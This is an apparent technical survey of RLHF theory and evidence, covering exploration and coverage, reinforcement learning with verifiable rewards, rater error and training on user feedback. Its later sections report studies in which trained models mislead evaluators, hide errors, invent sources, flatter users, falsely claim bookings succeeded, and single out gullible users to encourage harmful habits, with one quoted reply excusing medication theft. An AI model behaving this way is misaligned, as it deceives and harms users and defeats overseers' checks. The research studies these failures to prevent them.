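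The final policy also takes a lot of computation to use, because step 6 applies to every answer. In the example, each answer from the best policy takes 749 draws on average, even with perfectly tuned acceptance. Developers could train an ordinary model to imitate the sampler, but the theorem doesn't cover that training. They would also have to know roughly how large the coverage coefficient is, because the algorithm takes it as an input. Adapting the method to comparisons requires only a DPO-like loss in step 4, but it multiplies the number of labels needed by a factor exponential in the reward range.

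### The limits of bonuses in the loss

SpannerSampling explores at inference time by filtering what the model generates, while XPO and its relatives explore at training time by changing the loss. Foster and colleagues prove that changing the loss is not enough on its own.

They call an algorithm *proper* if every response it sends for labeling is an ordinary sample from some policy $\pi_\theta$ in the class. Online DPO and XPO are proper, and so is any method that picks its next policy by minimizing a loss over the class. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard but unproven conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness. Under that assumption, no proper algorithm can keep its labels polynomial in the number of features, 1/β and 1/ε while keeping its samples and running time polynomial in the number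 of features, $e^{1/\beta}$ and 1/ε. SpannerSampling, which is not proper, meets both requirements.

The proof turns a logic formula into a reward-learning problem. Responses correspond to the formula's clauses, and the hidden reward weights correspond to a true/false assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Any policy in the class puts almost all its probability on a useless response unless its θ already satisfies a large share of the clauses. A proper algorithm therefore has to solve the logic problem before it can collect an informative label.

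This answers, at least for worst-case features, a question Xie and colleagues raised about whether XPO's loss can be minimized efficiently. It doesn't show that a bonus is useless for any particular language model. The theorem doesn't cover the selection rules in the previous section, because a pair picked from sixteen samples is no longer an ordinary sample, but the lower bound on samples still applies to them.

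| Method | Labels in the worst case | Samples and running time |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Grow with the coverage coefficient | One sample per label |
| XPO | About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | No efficient algorithm exists in general, if the conjecture holds |
| SpannerSampling | About $d^2/(\beta \min\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$ | Polynomial, in proportion to the coverage coefficient |
| Token-level version | Polynomial in $d$ and response length | Polynomial in the token-level coefficient |

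### One token at a time

The last row of the table depends on a different way of searching. If a proof has ten steps and the base model takes the correct next step one time in ten, it produces the whole proof once in ten billion attempts. A learner that could tell after each step whether a good ending was still reachable would need only about ten attempts per step, or a hundred in all.

Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the best policy's and the reference policy's probability for a single next token. This coefficient can be 2 when the one for whole responses is $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. Their token-level algorithm works backward from the last token to the first. At each position, it collects a small set of informative partial responses and learns the value of the best continuation from each. It can return to any partial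 response and continue from there, which is easy with a language model. Each step can also be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof.

The gain requires a stronger assumption, that the best policy's choice of each next token is a simple function of known features. Linear rewards for whole responses don't imply this, because the value of a partial proof depends on everything that could follow it. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, with a much worse dependence on the other quantities than SpannerSampling.

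### What pretraining leaves within reach

If sampling costs depend on coverage, it matters how a base model acquires it. Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average penalty for assigning low probability to real text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this average hides what later training needs. They measure a model $\hat\pi$ against a target distribution π by its *coverage profile*,

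$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile at N is the share of the target's responses to which the model gives less than about 1/N of the probability the target gives them. Unlike the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of the target's probability to the model's, the profile measures how common large ratios are.

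Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that it matches the target if and only if the profile is good. With a number of samples proportional to N, it falls short of the target by about $\mathrm{Cov}_N$.

Two models with the same cross-entropy can differ sharply in how easily sampling finds the good responses. Suppose one model gives every good response half the probability it should have and puts the rest on nonsense. The other is right about 95% of the target's probability mass but makes the remaining 5% a million times too rare. Both have a KL divergence of about 0.69 nats from the target, and so the same cross-entropy. A few extra samples make up for the first model's error, but a thousand samples from the second will almost certainly include none of that 5%.

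Cross-entropy guarantees only that about $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$ samples are enough for a shortfall of ε. With a divergence of 2 nats over a whole response and ε = 0.1, that is about 500 million samples. The divergence usually grows with response length, and at 4 nats the number is about $10^{17}$.

Chen and colleagues prove that pretraining does better than this suggests. Whenever a model gives a training example N times too little probability, its log-likelihood drops by log N, so the best-fitting model can't do this to many examples. Unlike cross-entropy, the bound on the coverage profile therefore doesn't depend directly on length, and it improves as N grows. Part of the bound accounts for responses too rare to appear in the data. If a response has a probability of one in a thousand and never appears in the training set, the fitted model may give it zero probability, which makes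 the KL divergence infinite but raises the coverage profile by only one in a thousand.

The experiments use small models trained on a synthetic graph reasoning task with a known target distribution. KL divergence kept improving during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well at small N, but coverage predicted it better at large N. At large N, choosing checkpoints by a tournament that estimates coverage also gave better results than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence. KL divergence grew in proportion to the task's length, while the coverage profile hardly changed.

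The theory assumes that the training data already contain good responses at a reasonable rate. If they contain a correct answer 10% of the time, and the model fails to cover 1% of the data distribution, best-of-N may fall short by up to 10%. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for a proof that no one has written. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that best-of-N success predicts how well later reinforcement learning will work, but their theorems concern only best-of-N.

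### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model answers that the base model could not have found by sampling. Most of the evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, in which a program, not a human rater, checks the final answer to a math problem or runs code against tests.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on math, code and visual reasoning, with up to 32 billion parameters. The metric was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The trained models were better at k = 1, sometimes by nearly 30%, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science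 and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest grade-school math problems each had solved from the GSM8K dataset. At least one solution had correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Code, which is even harder to get right by accident, showed the same pattern.

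As training continued, the model became less likely to solve a problem when given many attempts. In one run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

The closed-form solution from the first section does not predict such a decline. If every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, that solution never makes a correct answer less likely, so pass@k could not fall at any k. The decline must come from how networks learn from limited samples. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time yields a success in only about 8% of batches of eight attempts. When all eight fail, their equal rewards give the model nothing to learn from, but updates for other problems still change the shared weights. Yue and colleagues found that using 32 attempts instead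 of eight slightly improved pass@k, although the base model still scored higher in the end.

Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. A weight this small barely constrains the policy, but that doesn't explain why the penalty lowered pass@128.

To test whether training had added new ways of reasoning, Yue and colleagues measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under its base model, which is lower when the text is more predictable. On two competition problems, these solutions were as predictable as the base model's own more typical ones. This is weaker evidence against new ways of reasoning than it seems, because perplexity is an average per token. If a solution of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1.2 under the base model and 1.1 under the trained one, the trained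 model is about $10^{38}$ times as likely to write that exact text. The size of this ratio also suggests that the coverage coefficient for exact texts is too pessimistic, since a base model can solve the same problem with many other texts.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, so this model learned from solutions it would rarely have written itself. The method works only if another model can already write them.

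*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward, when it always chose the most likely next token. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times per problem, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time on average. These answers were not rare, so the test shows little about answers with a probability of one in a million. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting. Longer training modestly improved reasoning.

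Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for longer training in the title of *ProRL*, that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) makes the opposing claim in its subtitle, *How Reinforcement Learning Constrains Language Models*. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with more training.

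*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can do what Yue and colleagues questioned, provided training follows a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems. The ten-step proof shows how that could work. If practice on shorter proofs raises the chance of each correct step from one in ten to one in two, the chance of the full proof rises from one in ten billion to about one in a thousand, without the model having to sample the full proof during that practice. The lower bound on samples rules out this kind of progress because its hidden response has no features in common with anything else.

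The disagreement is partly about how much a model's skills transfer between problems. The theory doesn't settle this, and sampling can't settle it completely. If a base model fails 1,024 times on a problem, its chance of success is probably below 0.3%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The training methods that Yue and colleagues tested all explored passively, learning only from the answers the models happened to produce. Their results are what one would expect from such methods, and they didn't test deliberate exploration.

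### Checkable answers and human preferences

None of these experiments used human preferences. A checking program can easily score all of a thousand samples and will almost certainly identify a single correct answer among them. Human raters can compare only a few, so another method has to select which samples they see.

SpannerSampling uses uncertainty in feature space to choose which samples to label. With a real language model, the features would have to come from the model's internal representations, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with DEPO. If those representations don't distinguish an excellent answer from a mediocre one, the filter will discard the excellent answer unlabeled. A reward model could rank the samples instead, but it would favor answers it overrates, and more samples would give it more of them to choose from.

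Even when a rater sees the right answer, one comparison provides little evidence that it is better. In the three-response example, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula prefer C to A only 60% of the time. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, has no direct counterpart for preferences, because no automatic check exists for the best answer to a request for advice. It is therefore unknown how often poor coverage, rather than poor labels, limits models trained on human preferences.

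## When the raters themselves are wrong

More comparisons average out random variation in raters' votes, but they don't help when raters consistently prefer the worse answer. The guarantees in the earlier sections rule out this case by assuming that raters' preferences are what the developers want the model to satisfy.

### Reward error and rater error

Until now, $r^*$ has meant both the reward behind raters' choices and the reward that developers intend. From here on it means only the intended reward, and $r_H$ is the reward that raters' choices express. $J$ is the KL-regularized objective computed with $r^*$, and $J_H$ is the same objective computed with $r_H$. Votes can only teach the reward model $r_H$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy by the intended reward and $\hat\pi$ is the learned one, adding and subtracting $J_H$ for both gives

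$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r^* - r_H\big]}_{\text{undervaluing of the best policy}} + \underbrace{J_H(\pi^*) - J_H(\hat\pi)}_{\text{regret by raters' preferences}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[r_H - r^*\big]}_{\text{overvaluing of the learned policy}}.$$

New labels reduce only the regret measured by raters' preferences. Earlier theorems bound this term. With unlimited labels and perfect optimization, it is zero or negative, because $\hat\pi$ is then the policy raters like best. The other two terms compare raters' preferences with the developers' intentions, and collecting more labels does not change how these differ.

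Optimization also increases how much raters overvalue the policy's responses. A response can have a high $r_H$ because it is good or because raters misjudge it, and training favors both kinds. The first section described the same effect for errors in the reward model. New labels exposed those errors, but they confirm errors that come from the raters themselves.

### A response that raters overvalue

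Suppose the running example has a fourth response, D, a confident answer with an invented source. D is worthless to the user, but raters value it at 1.2. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes how this happens in practice, where only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and preference pipelines skip that labor-intensive step. The reference policy produces D with probability 0.001, so A's probability drops to 0.997. The reward model has already learned the correct scores for B and C, and β is 0.05.

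| Response | Reference probability | Intended reward | Raters' reward | Probability under the policy raters like best | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.997 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 25% |
| B | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1.8% | 75% |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 1.2 | 97.6% | almost 0 |

Once raters have compared D often enough, the policy gives it about 98% of the probability, and the average intended reward falls to about 0.02. The shortfall on the intended objective is 0.98, up from 0.75 after the first faulty round. Overvaluing contributes 1.17, undervaluing contributes nothing, and the regret by raters' preferences is −0.19. The negative regret means that raters prefer the learned policy to the one that is best on the intended objective, so a developer who tracked only rater approval would conclude that training had succeeded.

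More labels make the reward model's estimate of D's score more precise. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula choose D over A 65% of the time and over C 55% of the time. After 40,000 comparisons of D with A, the estimate is 1.2, give or take about 0.01.

Better exploration finds D sooner. If the reward model initially scored D at 0.2, passive collection would miss it just as it missed C. An exploration bonus does not distinguish C from D, since both are rare and unlabeled. Finding C raises the average intended reward from 0.60 to 0.90, and finding D then lowers it to 0.02.

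The damage depends sharply on the size of the mistake. If raters valued D at 0.75 instead of 1.2, the policy would produce it less than 1% of the time, because C would still score higher. A heavier penalty also reduces the damage. At β = 0.1, the policy produces D 28% of the time and the average intended reward is 0.45, which is still below the untrained model's 0.60.

### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

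Rater error has been a problem since repeated preference collection began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on people's choices between short clips of behavior. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took one person less than an hour. The algorithm used both remedies from the earlier sections, since it kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved and chose the pairs about which it was most uncertain.

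In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the evaluators' angle. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth. Collecting more votes on the original footage would have continued to reward the behavior.

### Persuasive wrong answers

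In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens on average and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program for an algorithmic problem. Several readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its unit tests, 34 on average.

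Wen and colleagues used PPO to train the models on rewards that stood in for the judgments of ordinary raters. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in this kind of task (the "task-specific" signal), and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

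Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and both earned more for correct verdicts. In the table, false approvals are the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

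| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific signal | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general signal | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific signal, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by chance. Carelessness does not explain the errors, since readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

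The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on tests. Some of these programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the tests were written after training ended. One of them passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the evaluator's first test.

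The study did not test repeated collection, because it did not feed the evaluators' verdicts back into training. But a second round of labels would have contained these verdicts, so it would have marked most of the wrong answers to the reading questions as correct.

### A dispute about the setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the original experiment and found that its code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward model never saw the passages. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only get better at persuading. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model picked the same answer letter for about 98% of questions.

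With full passages for both the policy and the reward model, a newer base model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. Another run kept the newer base model but shortened the policy's passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so truncation alone does not explain the original result. The code for the programming task also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

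Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how much that incentive affects a normal training run. Wen's group replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters do not have time to check long texts either.

The reply has some force, since a rater who can't check is what makes D possible. But it doesn't explain why the policy should also lack the text, which a careful developer would provide. The figures for the reading task are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces persuasive errors. The programming result is better evidence, because most of the problems were intact. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers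 misled evaluators far less often.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model raters who are rational but badly informed. An assistant carries out a sequence of actions, and the rater sees only a partial record, such as a log. The rater forms a belief about what happened from that record and votes according to the reward expected under that belief. Standard training then optimizes the apparent reward instead of the real one, and so does DPO, because it uses the same votes.

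For each sequence of actions, the overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the apparent reward exceeds the real one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error $E^-$ measures the opposite gap. On average over a policy's behavior, and without a KL penalty,

$$J_{\text{apparent}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose the policy that looks best to raters isn't the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to them. The first policy has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the second, so its apparent value minus its real value is larger. It must therefore have a larger $E^+$, a smaller $E^-$, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for records that depend deterministically on what happened. They call a larger $E^+$ *deceptive inflation*, which corresponds to overvaluing in the three-term formula. They call a smaller $E^-$ *overjustification*, in which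 the policy gives up real value to avoid being undervalued.

In their examples, an agent installs software. In the first, the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If a package is missing from the log, the rater can't know whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. A trusting rater assumes that the agent skipped it and prefers that to a visible failure, so the agent learns to hide errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A suspicious rater takes the silence to mean that the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

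Knowing what raters believe does not always solve the problem. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so a learner can infer from votes only an average of the two rewards, weighted by the rater's beliefs. A reward function that assigns an enormous value to success with hidden errors can fit every possible vote, and no number of comparisons can rule it out. In small simulations, a learner with the correct model of the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases where standard training failed. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

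A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew the agent's policy exactly would give accurate feedback on average, even without seeing a log. Repeated collection might therefore help, since raters who repeatedly evaluate the latest policy could learn to distrust its typical behavior. But the theory assumes that raters' beliefs stay fixed, and evaluators in Wen's study were not told which model they were judging.

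Later work builds on this framework. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes that when raters see only a partial record, the reward model should be given only that record too. A reward model that is given the whole sequence can link raters' approval to an action they never saw. The paper claims only that this could help in theory. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from the same result for agents whose evaluators lack the time to read everything the agent did.

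### Biases in what raters prefer

Raters can also see the whole answer and still prefer the wrong one. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing preference data which found that responses matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. The best-known case in a deployed product is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which involved feedback from end users, a topic covered in the next section.

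Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far optimization amplifies such a bias. Suppose the reference policy shows a behavior in a share $p$ of its responses. The closed-form solution changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_1 - m_0\big),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of the multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ for responses with and without the behavior. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) When optimization is weak, this comes down to whether the responses that agree with a false belief earn a higher average reward than those that correct it. When it is strong, a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can decide the outcome even if the average points the other way.

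Shapira and colleagues observe that a model confident in its own knowledge, with $p$ near zero, is almost immune. But in the example, D starts with $p = 0.001$ and its share still rises by 97.5 percentage points, because its multiplier is about 26 billion, against an average of about 650,000 for the other responses.

In their experiments, reward gaps in favor of agreement were common and shifted behavior in every configuration. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above the reference policy's level while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. Such a penalty requires a way to detect the behavior. Agreement with a user's claim is fairly easy to detect, but developers would have to know about D before they could penalize it.

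The starting model also affects whether training finds such a response. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for training against a rubric, with a Qwen3-32B model as the judge. A model that had first imitated answers written to satisfy the rubric learned to claim that it met the requirements. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its responses contained such claims, compared with 1.7% for a model prepared by on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher on its own samples. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers under instructions to ignore mere claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second model's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. In this case, better instructions to the rater removed most of the overvaluing, but someone had to notice the pattern before writing them.

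### Rating after the outcome

Raters often judge an answer before its consequences are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training then rewards answers that raise expectations. They propose showing the rater an outcome first. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes unethical, so they use a language model to simulate what the user does next and how it turns out. The simulation can be inaccurate, but the answer being judged does not influence it, so the policy gains nothing by giving overly optimistic answers.

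They tested this on chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students. In the shopping task, a customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three products has it. A purchase without the feature scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer, judged the chatbot and simulated the outcomes. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the true score fell below zero, and the chatbot claimed 8K resolution for products that lacked it. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome raised both satisfaction and the true score.

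Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, both built on Llama 3 8B and trained with DPO.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate at which participants regretted their decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

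Right after the chat, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. Collecting more of these immediate ratings would not have separated them either. This is the clearest demonstration with human participants that the kind of label can matter more than the number of labels. However, the task suits the method, because one fact decides whether the purchase was good and the outcome follows at once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for longer chains of cause and effect. Simulating the results of advice about a career or a chronic illness would rely on assumptions that no one has checked.

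### Help for raters

Another approach is to make raters more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked people to check individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. An AI system that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, which raises the question of what people can still add.

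Human raters add something where the AI is unsure. The AI rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. When people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, which implies that they were right on about 85% of the 280 sentences.

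Raters relied too much on the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence when they saw these along with the evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same risk for persuasive assistants. As raters improved with practice, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made their judgments worse. For a project that collects comparisons every week, the best kind of help would therefore change over time.

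In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, so debate could in principle reveal what is wrong with D. Jain and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments is that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a passage only they have read. That condition will often hold when raters judge a stronger model. Wen and colleagues add that few tests of such techniques have used subtle, misleading errors.

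Raters' accuracy on ordinary answers also does not reliably predict how a policy will behave after optimization. Jain's sentences came from a deployed model that was not trained to win these raters' approval. A rater who misjudges only D is right about 99.8% of pairs from the reference policy, yet the trained policy still produces D 98% of the time. Assistance therefore needs to help raters judge the particular answers that training produces.

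### Expert checks

Experts with enough time could check a sample of the labels. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive judgments of the full record with many cheap judgments of the partial one. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) offers some evidence that a small share of reliable judgments is enough. A language model trained on an evaluator model's verdicts at first reasoned more accurately, but with longer training it learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. The problems had definite answers, so these checks contained no errors.

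In the four-response example, how developers use the checks matters as much as how many they collect. If experts supply some of the votes between A and D and developers pool them with the rest, D's fitted score falls only slowly. With 10% expert votes, the score is still about 1.07, above C's. About a third of the votes would have to come from experts before the policy produced D less than 1% of the time.

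Directly comparing experts with ordinary raters takes far less data. Experts prefer D to A 35% of the time and ordinary raters 65%, so about a dozen expert votes are enough to detect the gap at two standard errors. Developers could then discard the ordinary raters' votes on D.

They would also have to audit the right samples. D appears once in a thousand samples from the reference policy, so an audit of the original data would probably miss it. But almost every sample from the trained policy is D, so an audit after each round of collection would find the problem immediately, provided that someone with enough time can recognize the invented source.

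## Training on feedback from users

An audit after each round exposes D, the answer with the invented source, because the trained policy gives it to everyone. A model trained on feedback from its users may instead learn to give D only to those who like it, in which case most of its answers will look fine.

### How users differ from paid raters

Chatbot users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without being paid. These ratings keep arriving and usually concern the version now in use, so the collection loop described in earlier sections can run almost automatically in a deployed product. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also point out two commercial benefits: satisfied users come back, and their feedback lets developers adapt answers to each person.

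A thumbs-up rates one answer on its own, so DPO and Bradley–Terry reward models can't use it directly. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) was designed to train the policy on single answers labeled good or bad.

The model also has more information about a user than about a rater. A paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's prompt, so a policy can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share on average. A user writes the prompt, and the product may add notes from earlier conversations. Unlike most paid raters, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers chatted with the models they judged.

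Users also tend to rate advice before they have acted on it. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study were as satisfied with the misleading chatbot as with the honest one until they learned what they had bought. Developers can instruct paid raters to check a source or wait for an outcome, but they have no such control over users.

### Visible and hidden differences between users

The closed-form solution shows why information about the user matters. Let $r_u$ be the reward that users of type $u$ express. If the policy can tell the types apart, optimization treats each one separately:

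$$\pi(y \mid x, u) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If it can't, the same formula applies with the average reward $\bar r$ over all the users who send that prompt.

Suppose 2% of users value D at 1.2, as the raters in the previous section did, and the rest recognize the invented source and value it at 0, so the average reward for D is 0.024. At β = 0.05, a policy that can't tell users apart produces D about once in 400 million answers, and D would stay below 1% of answers until about 65% of users were fooled. A policy that can tell users apart gives D to the fooled users 98% of the time and gives everyone else A or C, regardless of how many users are fooled.

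D now makes up about 2% of all answers. An auditor would have to read about 150 random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The auditor couldn't detect the problem from average user satisfaction, because the fooled users are happier with D than they would be with C.

### Simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams and colleagues tested whether training finds such users. They used iterative collection with passive exploration, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. In each iteration, the current model talked with a batch of simulated users, and another language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rated the answers from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on both groups with one pass of KTO,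 and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

The experiments covered 28 sub-environments in four kinds of setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that training never repeated one.

| Setting | Sub-environments | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 12 | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
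| Booking assistance | 4 | A successful booking, although the booking tool always fails | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | 8 | A good experience after the user takes the risk | To leave out the risks, so that more users take it |
| Political questions | 4 | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

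Before training, the model behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Harmful behavior appeared within a few iterations and then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit said she was thinking of selling medication from her workplace. The trained model called the plan clever and told her that she was borrowing, not stealing.

Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became significantly more harmful. Williams and colleagues tuned these runs less and expect the results to understate the effect.

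They also asked a trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. The reasoning almost never led it away from harmful advice and usually justified the advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence about what drives the behavior, because the prompt pushed the model hard to explain its motives, and models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reach an answer.

### Targeting 2% of users

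In the runs in the table, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues considered this least realistic for the therapy-style setting, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so they made only some users exploitable and had the rest reward sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user that described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

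Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. When one trained model received nearly identical messages from two users who differed only in their listed character traits, it encouraged one user's habit and discouraged the other's.

Follow-up runs, with half of the users exploitable, varied the clues to a user's type:

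- When the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, the model learned to encourage the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the gullible profiles.
- When there was no profile and the messages gave little away, the model struggled to tell users apart after one turn but managed after two.
- When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out the type from the conversation. It then gave harmful answers to 75% of the exploitable users and 20% of the others.

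The last result falls between the two formulas above. Where the clues are uncertain, some users who never rewarded harmful answers receive them anyway.

### Safety data and filters

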